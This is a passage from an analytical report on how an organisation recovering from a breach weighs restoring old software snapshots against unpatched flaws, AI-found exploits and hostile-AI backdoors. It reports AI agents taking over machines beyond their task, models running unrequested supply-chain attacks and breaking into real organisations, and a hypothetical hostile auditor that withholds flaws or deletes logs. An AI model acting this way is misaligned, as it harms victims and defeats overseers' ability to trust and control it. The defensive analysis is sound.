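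The hospital's estimate of a 0.2% chance of exploitation with multipath TCP off was therefore probably too low. A break-in would cost €1 million and the backport is expected to cost €7,000, so leaving the fix out makes sense only if the chance of exploitation is below 0.7%. For an unpatched public server, the chance could easily exceed that over several months.

Switching the feature off is still worthwhile for anyone who doesn't use it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31669* describes another flaw in multipath TCP that an attacker could exploit remotely, and the same setting should protect against it.

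For the xz flaw, the hospital could use the single-threaded decoder, which is not affected according to XZ Utils, instead of applying Collin's patch. Unpacking large scans may take longer, and the staff would need to find any other program that calls the multithreaded decoder directly. Changing the setting is probably easier than patching if only one or two scripts need the change, but patching the library once is safer if many programs use the multithreaded decoder.

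### Keeping the machine off networks

A machine with no network connection is protected from remote attacks, including those that use unpublished flaws. Disconnecting it also blocks backdoors that wait for a connection. The xz backdoor, for example, responded to remote logins, so its owner could not have used it to get into an offline machine.

Files can still carry an attack to an offline machine. Stuxnet spread partly on USB drives, so it could reach computers with no internet connection. It used a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, and a user only had to open the folder in the file manager to trigger it. Similarly, to exploit the xz decoder flaw, an attacker only needs to get the victim to unpack a damaged file.

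A hospital can't go long without exchanging files, because it needs scans from outside clinics and has to send them results. It can reduce the risk by accepting only a few file types and converting them on a separate machine that the staff wipe regularly. Hostile files then reach that machine first, though an attacker who takes it over can still try to send something harmful in the converted files. Outgoing files also carry risk. For example, a backdoor on an offline build machine can alter every program compiled there without using a network.

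Disconnecting a machine can also disable alarms that people rely on. Hackaday reports that a hotel pool in Germany received too much chlorine during a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, and that the safety system's email warning never arrived. Fifteen guests were affected and four went to hospital. Before unplugging a machine, staff should find out which alarms depend on its connection and set up another way to deliver them.

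### Filtering what reaches the machine

If the machine has to stay connected, a filter can discard the data an attack needs. The attack on CVE-2026-98432 requires connection requests with IPv4 options, extra fields that ordinary traffic almost never uses. Red Hat published a firewall rule that drops TCP packets with these options. The rule covers both ordinary and multipath TCP, so it addresses much more of the flaw than switching off multipath TCP does. With this filter in front of its server, the hospital could more reasonably wait for an official backport.

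On OpenShift, Red Hat's system for running groups of containers, the rule misses traffic between containers if the administrator installs it only on the individual machines. It may also disrupt the few programs that use the options, so Red Hat recommends testing it first.

A filter this precise depends on knowing what the attack looks like. The Vanguard USA's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Java Flaw* (2026) reports that CISA recommended validating Base64 input, limiting its size and restricting access by users who have not logged in. The input that triggers the flaw can be as short as 64 letters followed by an equals sign, so a size limit loose enough for normal use would let it through. Validation could reject it as malformed, but would have to cover every place where a program accepts Base64. These places include login details, single sign-on data, form tokens and text in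 email headers, according to Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026).

A login requirement helps only if the check happens before the data reaches the faulty code. Several common Java web components decode a visitor's login details before checking them, so an attacker can reach the flaw through the server's own login page. Hackaday describes a simpler case, a refrigeration controller that inserted the submitted username into a system command before checking the password. The login check would therefore have to run on a separate machine in front of the old one.

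Another approach is to allow only expected traffic and block everything else, which doesn't require knowing about any particular flaw. The attack on Optimizely, a website testing service, shows how often such rules are too loose. Websites can tell a visitor's browser which sources it may load code from. After the attack, the monitoring company Report URI found that 74 of the affected sites had such a policy, but only 24 of those policies blocked the malicious code and the other 50 let it through. Another 68 affected sites had no policy. These filters ran in visitors' browsers, so the proportion can't be applied directly to a firewall in front of an old server, but people setting firewall rules face the same temptation to allow too much.

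The filter is also software and may have its own flaws or backdoors. CVE-2026-139281 lets an attacker bypass the Linux kernel's built-in firewall with specially divided IPv6 packets. In one example, the firewall records a packet as going to port 53 (used for name lookups), but the kernel delivers its contents to port 9999. Cnews.cz's *Kritická díra v linuxovém jádře* dates the flaw to January 2006, so a Linux snapshot from any later year probably has it. Red Hat offered only one workaround, disabling IPv6, according to Cybernews' *Hackers can bypass Linux firewalls with crafted IPv6 packets*.

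A backdoor in the isolating layer would be even worse, because the layer has to accept outside traffic and can often reach everything behind it. Many organisations protect internal machines by allowing remote access only through one login server running sshd, the program that the xz backdoor targeted. If that server had run the malicious version of xz, the attacker could have used it to get past the barrier. Two firewalls from unrelated suppliers, one behind the other, give better protection, because an attacker would need a way through both. Unplugging the network cable avoids the problem, because the isolation then doesn't depend on software.

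### Confining the program

Confinement limits what an attacker can do after taking over a program. A common method is to run the program in a container, which restricts the files and network connections it can use. But the containers on a machine share its kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel vulnerability from inside one may gain control of the whole machine.

Such flaws can survive for a long time. Tencent's *SCTPhantom* (2026) describes an 18-year-old flaw in the kernel's code for SCTP, a rarely used network protocol. An AI system turned it into an attack that escaped from a container on the machines tested. But an old copy can avoid some flaws that affect newer versions. In June 2026 AlmaLinux reported another container escape that affected version 10 but not versions 8 and 9. The published exploit needed a feature that lets ordinary users create their own isolated environments,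 so administrators who did not need that feature could disable it to block the exploit.

OpenAI's October 2026 search of the Linux kernel suggests that confinement may do little against a strong attacker. The search produced 948 working exploits, for about $1,279 each, that gave an ordinary user full control of a standard desktop Linux system. According to Hackaday, OpenAI advises people to assume for now that a well-resourced attacker with even a limited account on an unpatched machine can take it over completely. An old copy that is never patched stays open to such a takeover permanently. A container may still stop automated attacks or an attacker who has no kernel exploit.

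A virtual machine, which imitates a complete computer with its own kernel, is a stronger barrier because an attacker who takes over its contents still has to break out of it. But the software that runs virtual machines has flaws too. OSV's kernel advisory *ALSA 2026:19568* includes one in KVM, the part of Linux that runs them. If there is enough hardware, running each important service on its own computer avoids relying on KVM.

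### Temporary advice and long-term use

The official advice on these flaws assumes that the administrator will patch soon. CISA described its Java4Shell measures as temporary, for use where immediate patching is not feasible, and told organisations to prioritise internet-connected systems. Red Hat does not consider its firewall rule a substitute for updating. Ubuntu's security team considers updates the only appropriate mitigation for CVE-2026-98432. GitLab decided to upgrade its one component with the affected Java version even though it had judged the flaw not exploitable there.

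A workaround that is adequate for a week may fail within a year, because someone may publish a different attack on the same flaw or a staff member may switch a disabled feature back on for a new program. Anyone who keeps an old copy unpatched therefore has to review each workaround whenever new information about the flaw appears. Removing components takes less ongoing work than filtering for individual flaws, so it is better suited to long-term use.

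### One old copy in three roles

Suppose the hospital installs its January 2023 Linux snapshot on a computer that compiles programs and has no network connection. Later it uses the same computer as a file server for its own staff, and finally as a public web server. The software still dates from January 2023, but each new use lets attackers reach more of its known flaws.

| Where the flaw is | Offline build machine | Internal file server | Public web server |
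|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that open files | Through source archives brought in | If the server opens files it stores | If the server opens uploaded files |
| Kernel code that only a local program can attack | Through malicious build scripts | After another break-in | After a break-in through the web software |
| File-sharing services | No | From the internal network | No, if the staff remove them |
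| Kernel code for incoming connections | No | From the internal network | From anywhere |
| Web software | No | No | From anywhere |

Even offline, the build machine is exposed to more than flaws in file-reading tools, because compiling a program usually means running scripts that came with its source code. Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel IPv6 Multicast Routing Use-After-Free Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) describes a typical kernel flaw that an attacker can exploit only after running code on the machine, which a malicious build script would allow. The hospital should therefore compile only source it has reason to trust, and reinstall the machine between important builds.

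As a file server, the machine accepts requests from every office computer. The kernel advisory with the KVM flaw also lists a memory error in NFS, a file-sharing service, but attackers can reach it only if the machine offers NFS. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB* reports another memory error in ksmbd, which shares files with Windows computers from inside the Linux kernel. The hospital's intruders had administrator rights on its network, so the staff should treat requests from inside the network as potentially hostile until they have rebuilt the office computers too.

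On the public internet, attackers look for vulnerable machines without choosing a particular victim. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted multipath TCP connections on the usual port for secure websites, and saw other people scanning for what looked like the same weakness. An attacker who broke in through the web software could also use the many kernel flaws that require running code on the machine, leaving few of the copy's serious flaws out of reach.

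The earlier formula for the best age of a copy can account for this if *N* includes only reachable flaws. The table uses the weaker attacker (*q* = 0.05), one planted backdoor a year, an average dwell time of one year and 1,000 undisclosed flaws at the cutoff date. It treats one backdoor as equal in harm to 1,000 usable flaws. The shares of flaws that are reachable are invented.

| Role | Share of flaws reachable | Best age without patches |
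|---|---|---|
| Offline build machine | 2% | 7.4 years |
| Internal file server | 10% | 5.1 years |
| Public web server | 50% | 2.8 years |

The harm from a backdoor also depends on the machine's role. If the web server holds only public pages, a backdoor there might be only as harmful as 100 flaws, and the current copy is then the best choice under the formula. Many backdoors would not work on an offline machine such as the build machine. If only one in ten would work there, the best age for its copy falls to 4.1 years. But a backdoor that altered every program compiled there might be ten times as harmful as assumed, which would bring the best age back to 7.4 years.

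The hospital could therefore use an old snapshot for the build machine and a much newer one for the public server, provided that the old compiler can build the required programs. It should also plan for changes in a machine's role. If someone later wants to connect the build machine to the network to avoid carrying files back and forth, the staff should first reinstall it from a newer copy or patch the flaws that the connection would make reachable.

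## How a hostile AI changes the balance: experiments and incidents

AI systems can now find and exploit hundreds of accidental flaws, and a few have tampered with software in tests. Someone rebuilding after an attack by a hostile AI therefore has a strong reason to restore a copy from before the AI could have changed anything. But AI systems also helped repair thousands of flaws in 2026, and such a copy lacks those repairs.

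### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI ran its search in mid-October 2026 against the latest Linux kernel on a standard desktop system. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the run cost $1.2 million and produced a patch for each of the 948 flaws it confirmed.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the AI agents examined only about 7% of the kernel's code, the part that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. Within 12 hours they had listed 2,308 possible bugs, and they reproduced 1,724 of these in 30 hours. The most promising bugs led to 1,169 working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control. Many of the attacks relied on the same flaws, so together they exploited 948 distinct flaws. Exploiting any of these flaws requires an account on the machine or control of a program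 running there, so the figure doesn't cover flaws that let in a stranger from the internet.

In an early run, the agents reported 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had used a different undisclosed flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check. The 20 attacks still worked, so the difference would not have mattered to an attacker.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* remarked that OpenAI's account reads like marketing for an upcoming model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies that model as GPT-6 Cyber. The figures come from OpenAI, but the company has sent the kernel's maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, so outsiders can check much of the claim.

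The run doesn't show what share of the kernel's flaws an AI can find (*q* in the earlier model), because nobody knows the total, but the overlap with other people's discoveries gives a clue. When OpenAI finished after ten days, 61 flaws already had a fix in the main kernel, 43 had one waiting and 299 were under public discussion. Help Net Security and TechRadar count these among the 948, while Hackaday describes them as additional flaws. If they were among the 948 and other people found them independently, everyone else had found about 43% of what OpenAI found, whereas RAND's 2017 study put rediscovery at under 6% a year. In that case, a hostile AI would probably find many of the same flaws as the defenders.

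When an AI finds no more flaws, it may only have reached the limit of its ability. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had developed 24 exploits of this kind. If the two tests were similar, the older model missed at least 97% of the flaws that the newer one found.

OpenAI also tested the system on a hardened kernel with fewer reachable parts, adapted from Google's kernelCTF competition. The system produced 21 exploits that gave full control for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. That is not much more than the $1,279 each on the standard desktop, although the first few flaws may be the cheapest to find.

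These prices would not necessarily stop a hostile AI. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes criminals who broke into companies' cloud accounts in 2026 and used AI models at the victims' expense. In the worst cases, the charges reached $1 million, enough to cover most of the cost of the kernel search, before anyone stopped the abuse.

### Attacks built from published fixes

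In September 2026 Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, described such a case. Google's analysts had found an exposed server running a system of AI agents called exploit_agent. After a patch for a popular web application was announced, the system worked out what the patch repaired, wrote an attack and launched it without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims.

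NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many organisations were affected, or establish that an exploit written by the system had led to the thefts. The system also worked on flaws that vendors had already fixed, which is much easier than finding unknown ones. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google explained that an attacker working on a fixed flaw can concentrate on a small set of sources, such as the two versions of the code and the release notes, while finding an unknown flaw takes a broader analysis.

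Attackers have begun to use AI for unknown flaws too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which the company believes an attacker used AI to help develop an exploit for an undisclosed flaw. Exploits of undisclosed flaws rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August, but the count doesn't show how many involved AI.

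For now, most attackers use AI to do familiar things faster. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, said attackers still go after "known, unfixed issues" (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). In August 2026, an attacker who probably used AI tools hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, four days after the flaws were disclosed (TechRadar, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*).

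AI systems have also exploited published flaws without an attacker's orders. SecurityWeek reported that on 19 July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take full control of a machine inside the company, then reached connected systems. A machine restored from an old copy would have many more published flaws for such agents to exploit.

Many AI-written exploits still fail. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

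### The attacker who gains most from an old copy

The earlier model assumed that an attacker can use every published flaw. In practice, a human team has time to turn only some of them into working attacks. Let *r* be the share of published flaws that the attacker can use and *q*, as before, the share of undisclosed flaws. If both copies have *N* flaws in total and flaws become public at a rate of μ a year, a copy *a* years old has

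(*r* − *q*)*N*(1 − e^(−μ*a*))

more usable flaws than the current version. The table uses the same numbers as before (1,000 flaws, μ = 0.3, three years) and invented values for the attackers' abilities.

| Attacker | *r* | *q* | Extra usable flaws in the old copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team with limited time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 53 |
| AI that works mostly from published fixes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 504 |
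| AI that finds most flaws itself | 0.95 | 0.90 | 30 |

As AI improves, the added risk of running an old copy first rises and then falls. Exploit_agent resembles the AI in the middle row, and the kernel search shows AI moving towards the last. An old copy on the internet would face all three attackers. Even if the hospital's main attacker is an AI that patches don't hinder, ordinary criminals with cheaper tools will still try the published flaws.

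### AI systems that tampered with software

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in 2026 that agents had pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, which he rejected. Lasse Collin faced similar pressure before the xz attack, but he gave in to people he took for impatient users.

The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a fully simulated environment and with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, against targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The results are for the model without those filters, and they don't show whether a careful maintainer would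 have noticed the tampering.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, created a malicious PyPI package that ran on 15 systems.

These cases show that some models will attempt a supply-chain attack and can carry out the technical steps. None shows that an AI has planted a backdoor that stayed hidden for a long time. To last for years, a backdoor also has to survive reviews, updates and other people's curiosity, and nobody has tested whether an AI's backdoor could. There has also been too little time to observe this. If one of the 2026 models planted a backdoor in the spring, its dwell time would still be under a year.

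Google's analysts consider current attack tools fast but noisy, leaving traces that help defenders recognise them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that they expect attacks to become stealthier and forecast sophisticated, fully autonomous ones within three to six months. Noisy break-ins are in any case a poor guide to how well an AI could hide a few malicious lines in a program, since the two tasks require different skills.

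### A cutoff before the AI's first access

The date of first access is the earliest date the hostile AI could have changed any of the software. It may have made changes using a stolen password, as a coding assistant whose work people accepted, or through a package that others installed. A snapshot from before that date contains none of the AI's backdoors, however many it planted and however well it hid them. An even older snapshot gives no extra protection against that AI.

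Ordinary intruders also have a date of first access, but an AI could do much more after that date. Suppose it had access for eight months and planted 200 backdoors across several thousand packages. A review with a 99% chance of finding each one would miss two on average and would have only about a 13% chance of finding them all. A copy made before the access began would contain none of these backdoors, so it would not need to be reviewed for them.

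A hostile AI model could not have tampered with software before its training began. The developer should know that date, whereas investigators may never learn when a human group first entered a network. If access logs are missing or unreliable, the start of training can therefore serve as the earliest possible date of compromise. This limit does not hold if an earlier model was also hostile, or if a person or another AI had already planted a backdoor that the hostile AI then used.

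The cutoff applies to software, not to the data restored with it. The hospital will want last week's patient records on its two-year-old system. An AI that expected a return to old software could have left files that exploit its flaws. Staff would therefore have to treat even the hospital's own recent documents, images and databases as untrusted input.

### When the suspect wrote the fixes

A rebuilder who rejects everything a hostile AI might have written could lose most of the code written recently. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Neither company is typical of the software industry.

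Nobody could review three quarters of a large company's new code the way Collin reviewed xz. The rebuilder would first have to work out which changes to check. A repository may record only which account submitted each change, and an employee's account could have submitted code written by several AI models as well as the employee's own.

How much code is suspect also depends on whether one copy of a model or the whole model turned hostile. If somebody stole one copy and retrained it to attack, the code that other copies wrote for ordinary customers may be fine. If the model was already hostile when its training ended, everything it wrote is suspect, including its reviews of other people's code. Developers could identify the suspect code much more easily if they recorded the model, version and date for each AI-written change, along with the person or system that approved it. They would have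 to keep these records where the AI could not edit them.

Fixes raise the same problem in a concentrated form, because one OpenAI system wrote all 948 kernel patches. OpenAI's researchers review each patch before sending it to the maintainers. The patches' risks are linked, like those of fixes from a single infiltrated project. If the model is hostile, it had 948 opportunities to hide something and could choose the best one.

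An attacker doesn't need many chances if the reviewers also rely on AI. If the same model writes and checks a fix, the check adds little protection against deliberate tampering. Canonical uses several models to write and judge patches, which helps if the models come from unrelated developers.

### What a copy from before 2026 misses

The earlier model assumed that programmers add new mistakes as fast as they repair old ones, so an attacker who could find every flaw gained nothing from an old copy. If AI-led repair work has reduced the number of flaws in the current version from *N* to *M*, the old copy has

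(1 − *q*)*N*(1 − e^(−μ*a*)) + *q*(*N* − *M*)

more usable flaws. (This takes *r* as 1 again, so that the attacker can use every published flaw.) When *q* is 1, the difference is *N* − *M*. The table gives the difference for a three-year-old copy with 1,000 flaws.

| Flaws in the current version (*M*) | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 564 | 59 | 0 |
| 800 | 574 | 239 | 200 |
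| 400 | 594 | 599 | 600 |

In the last row, the attacker's ability makes almost no difference. About 593 of the old copy's flaws have become public in three years. With *M* at 400, the current version is close to the old copy with those flaws repaired and no new ones added, so it is better by about 600 flaws against any attacker. The argument that a strong AI makes old copies acceptable therefore depends on new code still adding about as many flaws as people repair.

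Repair work has increased. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* describes a slide by the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman showing vulnerabilities rising from around 500 per release to roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. TechSpot (2026) describes the same numbers as CVEs fixed in each release. A snapshot from just before version 7.0 would lack more than 3,000 fixes from those two releases alone.

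A large number of repairs doesn't prove that few flaws remain, because programmers may also be adding flaws faster, especially if they accept more AI-written code than they can read. Repairs also take time to reach users. When OpenAI finished its analysis, nearly all the 948 flaws were still in the main version of the kernel, so a fully updated machine was little safer than an outdated one against an attacker who knew about them. The difference grows as maintainers accept the patches and distributions ship them.

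Having fewer flaws may also make little difference to the outcome. If each usable flaw has an independent 1% chance of leading to a break-in, an attacker who can find them all has a more than 99.9% chance of breaking in when there are 1,000 flaws, 98% when there are 400, and 18% when there are 20. Against the strongest attackers, AI-led repair therefore makes a large difference only once it has removed almost all the flaws. That may be possible for a compression library, but it seems a long way off for a kernel with 40 million lines of code.

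Many of the repairs missing from an older copy are also missing from a more recent one. Anthropic reported that many of the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old when it was repaired. Such flaws are present in copies from both 2015 and 2025. Once a rebuilder has chosen a copy that predates the 2026 repairs, going back another year adds less risk than giving up those repairs did.

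The rebuilder could keep the old copy and add the 2026 patches selectively. But AI systems found many of the flaws, and wrote many of the patches, in the same months when a hostile AI would most likely have had access. The patches that would help the old copy most are therefore among those whose origin is hardest to trust.

### One copy that everyone shares

After a large incident, many organisations would probably choose the same snapshot, such as the last release of a major distribution before the date of first access. An attacker would then need to study only that snapshot. If one exploit costs $1,279 and works at 10,000 organisations, it costs about 13 cents per victim. The attacker can also prepare without access to any victim, because anyone can download an old public release and test attacks on it privately.

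AI models can find flaws in old software too. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security firm Forescout tested generally available AI models on a limited budget and found flaws in discontinued devices that no vendor will patch. An official snapshot without fixes would be vulnerable in the same way.

The current version of a popular program is also a widely shared target, but it changes. An update can repair a flaw or rearrange the code so that an existing exploit stops working, and the attacker has to start again. Such changes help against attackers who need months to develop an exploit, but much less against one that can produce a new list of candidate bugs in 12 hours.

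Sharing a copy also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose 100 hospitals each face a 10% chance that the attacker finds a reliable way into their system. If their systems are unrelated, about ten will be compromised, and the other 90 can take over their patients. If all 100 run the same copy, there is a 90% chance that none is compromised and a 10% chance that all are. Both cases average ten compromised hospitals, but a country can cope with losing ten much more easily than with losing all 100 at once.

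Even if the hospitals used snapshots from different dates, most of their systems would share old flaws such as CVE-2026-98432 in Linux. Using different operating systems would help more, although programs such as xz run on many of them. A national recovery plan could at least avoid running both the main and the backup system of an essential service from the same snapshot.

The one large benefit of sharing is that many organisations can split the cost of a thorough audit. Most hospitals could not afford a $1.2 million kernel search, but it would be a small expense for a national government. If somebody repaired the shared copy before use, the attacker would have to find flaws that the audit had missed.

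### How far another AI could check the work

An AI that the rebuilders trust could search an old copy for flaws and repair them without bringing in later versions. OpenAI's 948 patches suggest that the low repair rates for kernel crashes mentioned earlier are out of date, though the number of patches that maintainers accept unchanged will be a better test.

The CVE entries published since the cutoff date would be a good starting point for the auditor. In describing its Patch the Planet programme, OpenAI reports that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits built a system that takes past CVEs, extracts the pattern behind each and searches other code for similar mistakes. Such a system could search an old copy for the published flaws and for similar ones that nobody has reported.

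Choosing an AI model to audit code means deciding whom to trust. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that people who use a model on a company's servers have to trust that company to provide appropriate answers. A model on the rebuilder's own machines is somewhat safer, he argues, but it can still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained it. He also warns that a model's behaviour can't be trusted once it reads third-party input, because an attacker can write input that makes it misbehave. Auditing suspect code is almost entirely reading third-party input, and a hostile AI could leave comments or odd constructions in a program to mislead a model that later checked it.

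Attackers also target the programs people use to access AI models. On 29 October 2026, somebody uploaded a malicious version of Anthropic's coding extension to the marketplace of the code editor Cursor, under the extension's official name. Hackaday reports that it was available for about eleven hours, was installed by at most 5,000 users, and differed from the genuine version only by 66 added lines. It gave the attacker remote access to the machine. North Korean attackers altered settings in companies' code repositories so that starting Claude Code also downloaded a backdoor. An auditor needs its own clean snapshot of the surrounding tools as well as the model.

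One option is to archive a model with public weights from before the date of first access and run it as an auditor on a machine with no network. Public models are already useful for this work. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects. Like archived software, an archived model is less likely to be compromised but may be out of date. It may be a generation behind the attacker, and the gap between 24 and 948 exploits suggests that a generation can make a large difference.

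Some of an auditor's results are easy to check even if nobody trusts it. If it reports a flaw and supplies a file that crashes the old program, the staff can run the program on that file on an isolated machine and see whether it crashes. A person can then write the repair and run the same test again. If the auditor writes the repair, somebody still has to read the new code to see whether it does anything else. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, people review consequential changes in the company's own defensive work and independently verify the fixes in use.

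The flaws that an auditor leaves out are much harder to check than the ones it reports. A hostile model could earn a good reputation by reporting 99 real flaws and keep the hundredth for later. Comparing the findings of two unrelated models gives some protection. If each finds 100 flaws and 90 are the same, the combined list of 110 probably covers nearly all that such models can find, unless both are weak in the same places or one developer trained its model on the other model's output.

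Like Collin, an AI auditor can't prove whether a flaw was deliberate. The rebuilder needs to repair the flaw either way, but intent matters when they decide whether to trust the author's other work.

### If nobody knows the date of first access

Investigators may set the date of first access too late, as SolarWinds at first did. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during evaluations going back to April. If asked in June, it might have said that this had never happened. A hostile AI with access to the logs could also delete the early entries.

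When the date of first access is uncertain, each step back to an older version adds some chance of predating it. Suppose the investigators think there is a 50% chance that first access was in the last six months, 80% that it was in the last year, 95% in the last two years and 99% in the last three. Suppose also that leaving the AI's backdoors in the rebuilt system is as harmful as 1,000 usable flaws. The table compares the harm each step avoids with the usable flaws it adds, assuming for now that the old and current versions each have 1,000 flaws in total. All the figures are invented.

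| Moving the cutoff back | Harm avoided, in flaws | Flaws added, *q* = 0.9 | Flaws added, *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From today to 6 months ago | 500 | 14 | 132 |
| From 6 months to 1 year | 300 | 12 | 114 |
| From 1 to 2 years | 150 | 19 | 182 |
| From 2 to 3 years | 40 | 14 | 135 |

Against an AI that finds 90% of flaws itself, every step in the table is worth taking, and going back a fourth year would help about as much as it hurt. If the attacker finds only 5%, the rebuilder should go back just one year. A rebuilder who faces both kinds of attacker could go back three years and then block access to the machines as far as possible, so that the additional published flaws matter less.

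The repairs of 2026 can change the answer. If they have cut the current version's flaws to 400, restoring a copy from before the repairs adds another 540 usable flaws when *q* is 0.9. For a rebuilder in December 2026, the one-year-old copy then avoids harm equal to 800 flaws and adds about 566, so it is still the better choice. If the backdoors were only half as harmful, the old copy would avoid harm equal to 400 flaws and still add 566, and the current version would be better. The choice therefore depends on guesses that nobody can make precisely.

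A developer that keeps an unalterable log of when each model first received tools, network access and permission to submit code could narrow the possible start of a compromise from a range of years to a few days. Organisations that might have to rebuild could likewise save a dated snapshot every month or so on media that no connected system can overwrite. If investigators then date the compromise to March, a hospital can restore its February copy instead of one from three years earlier.
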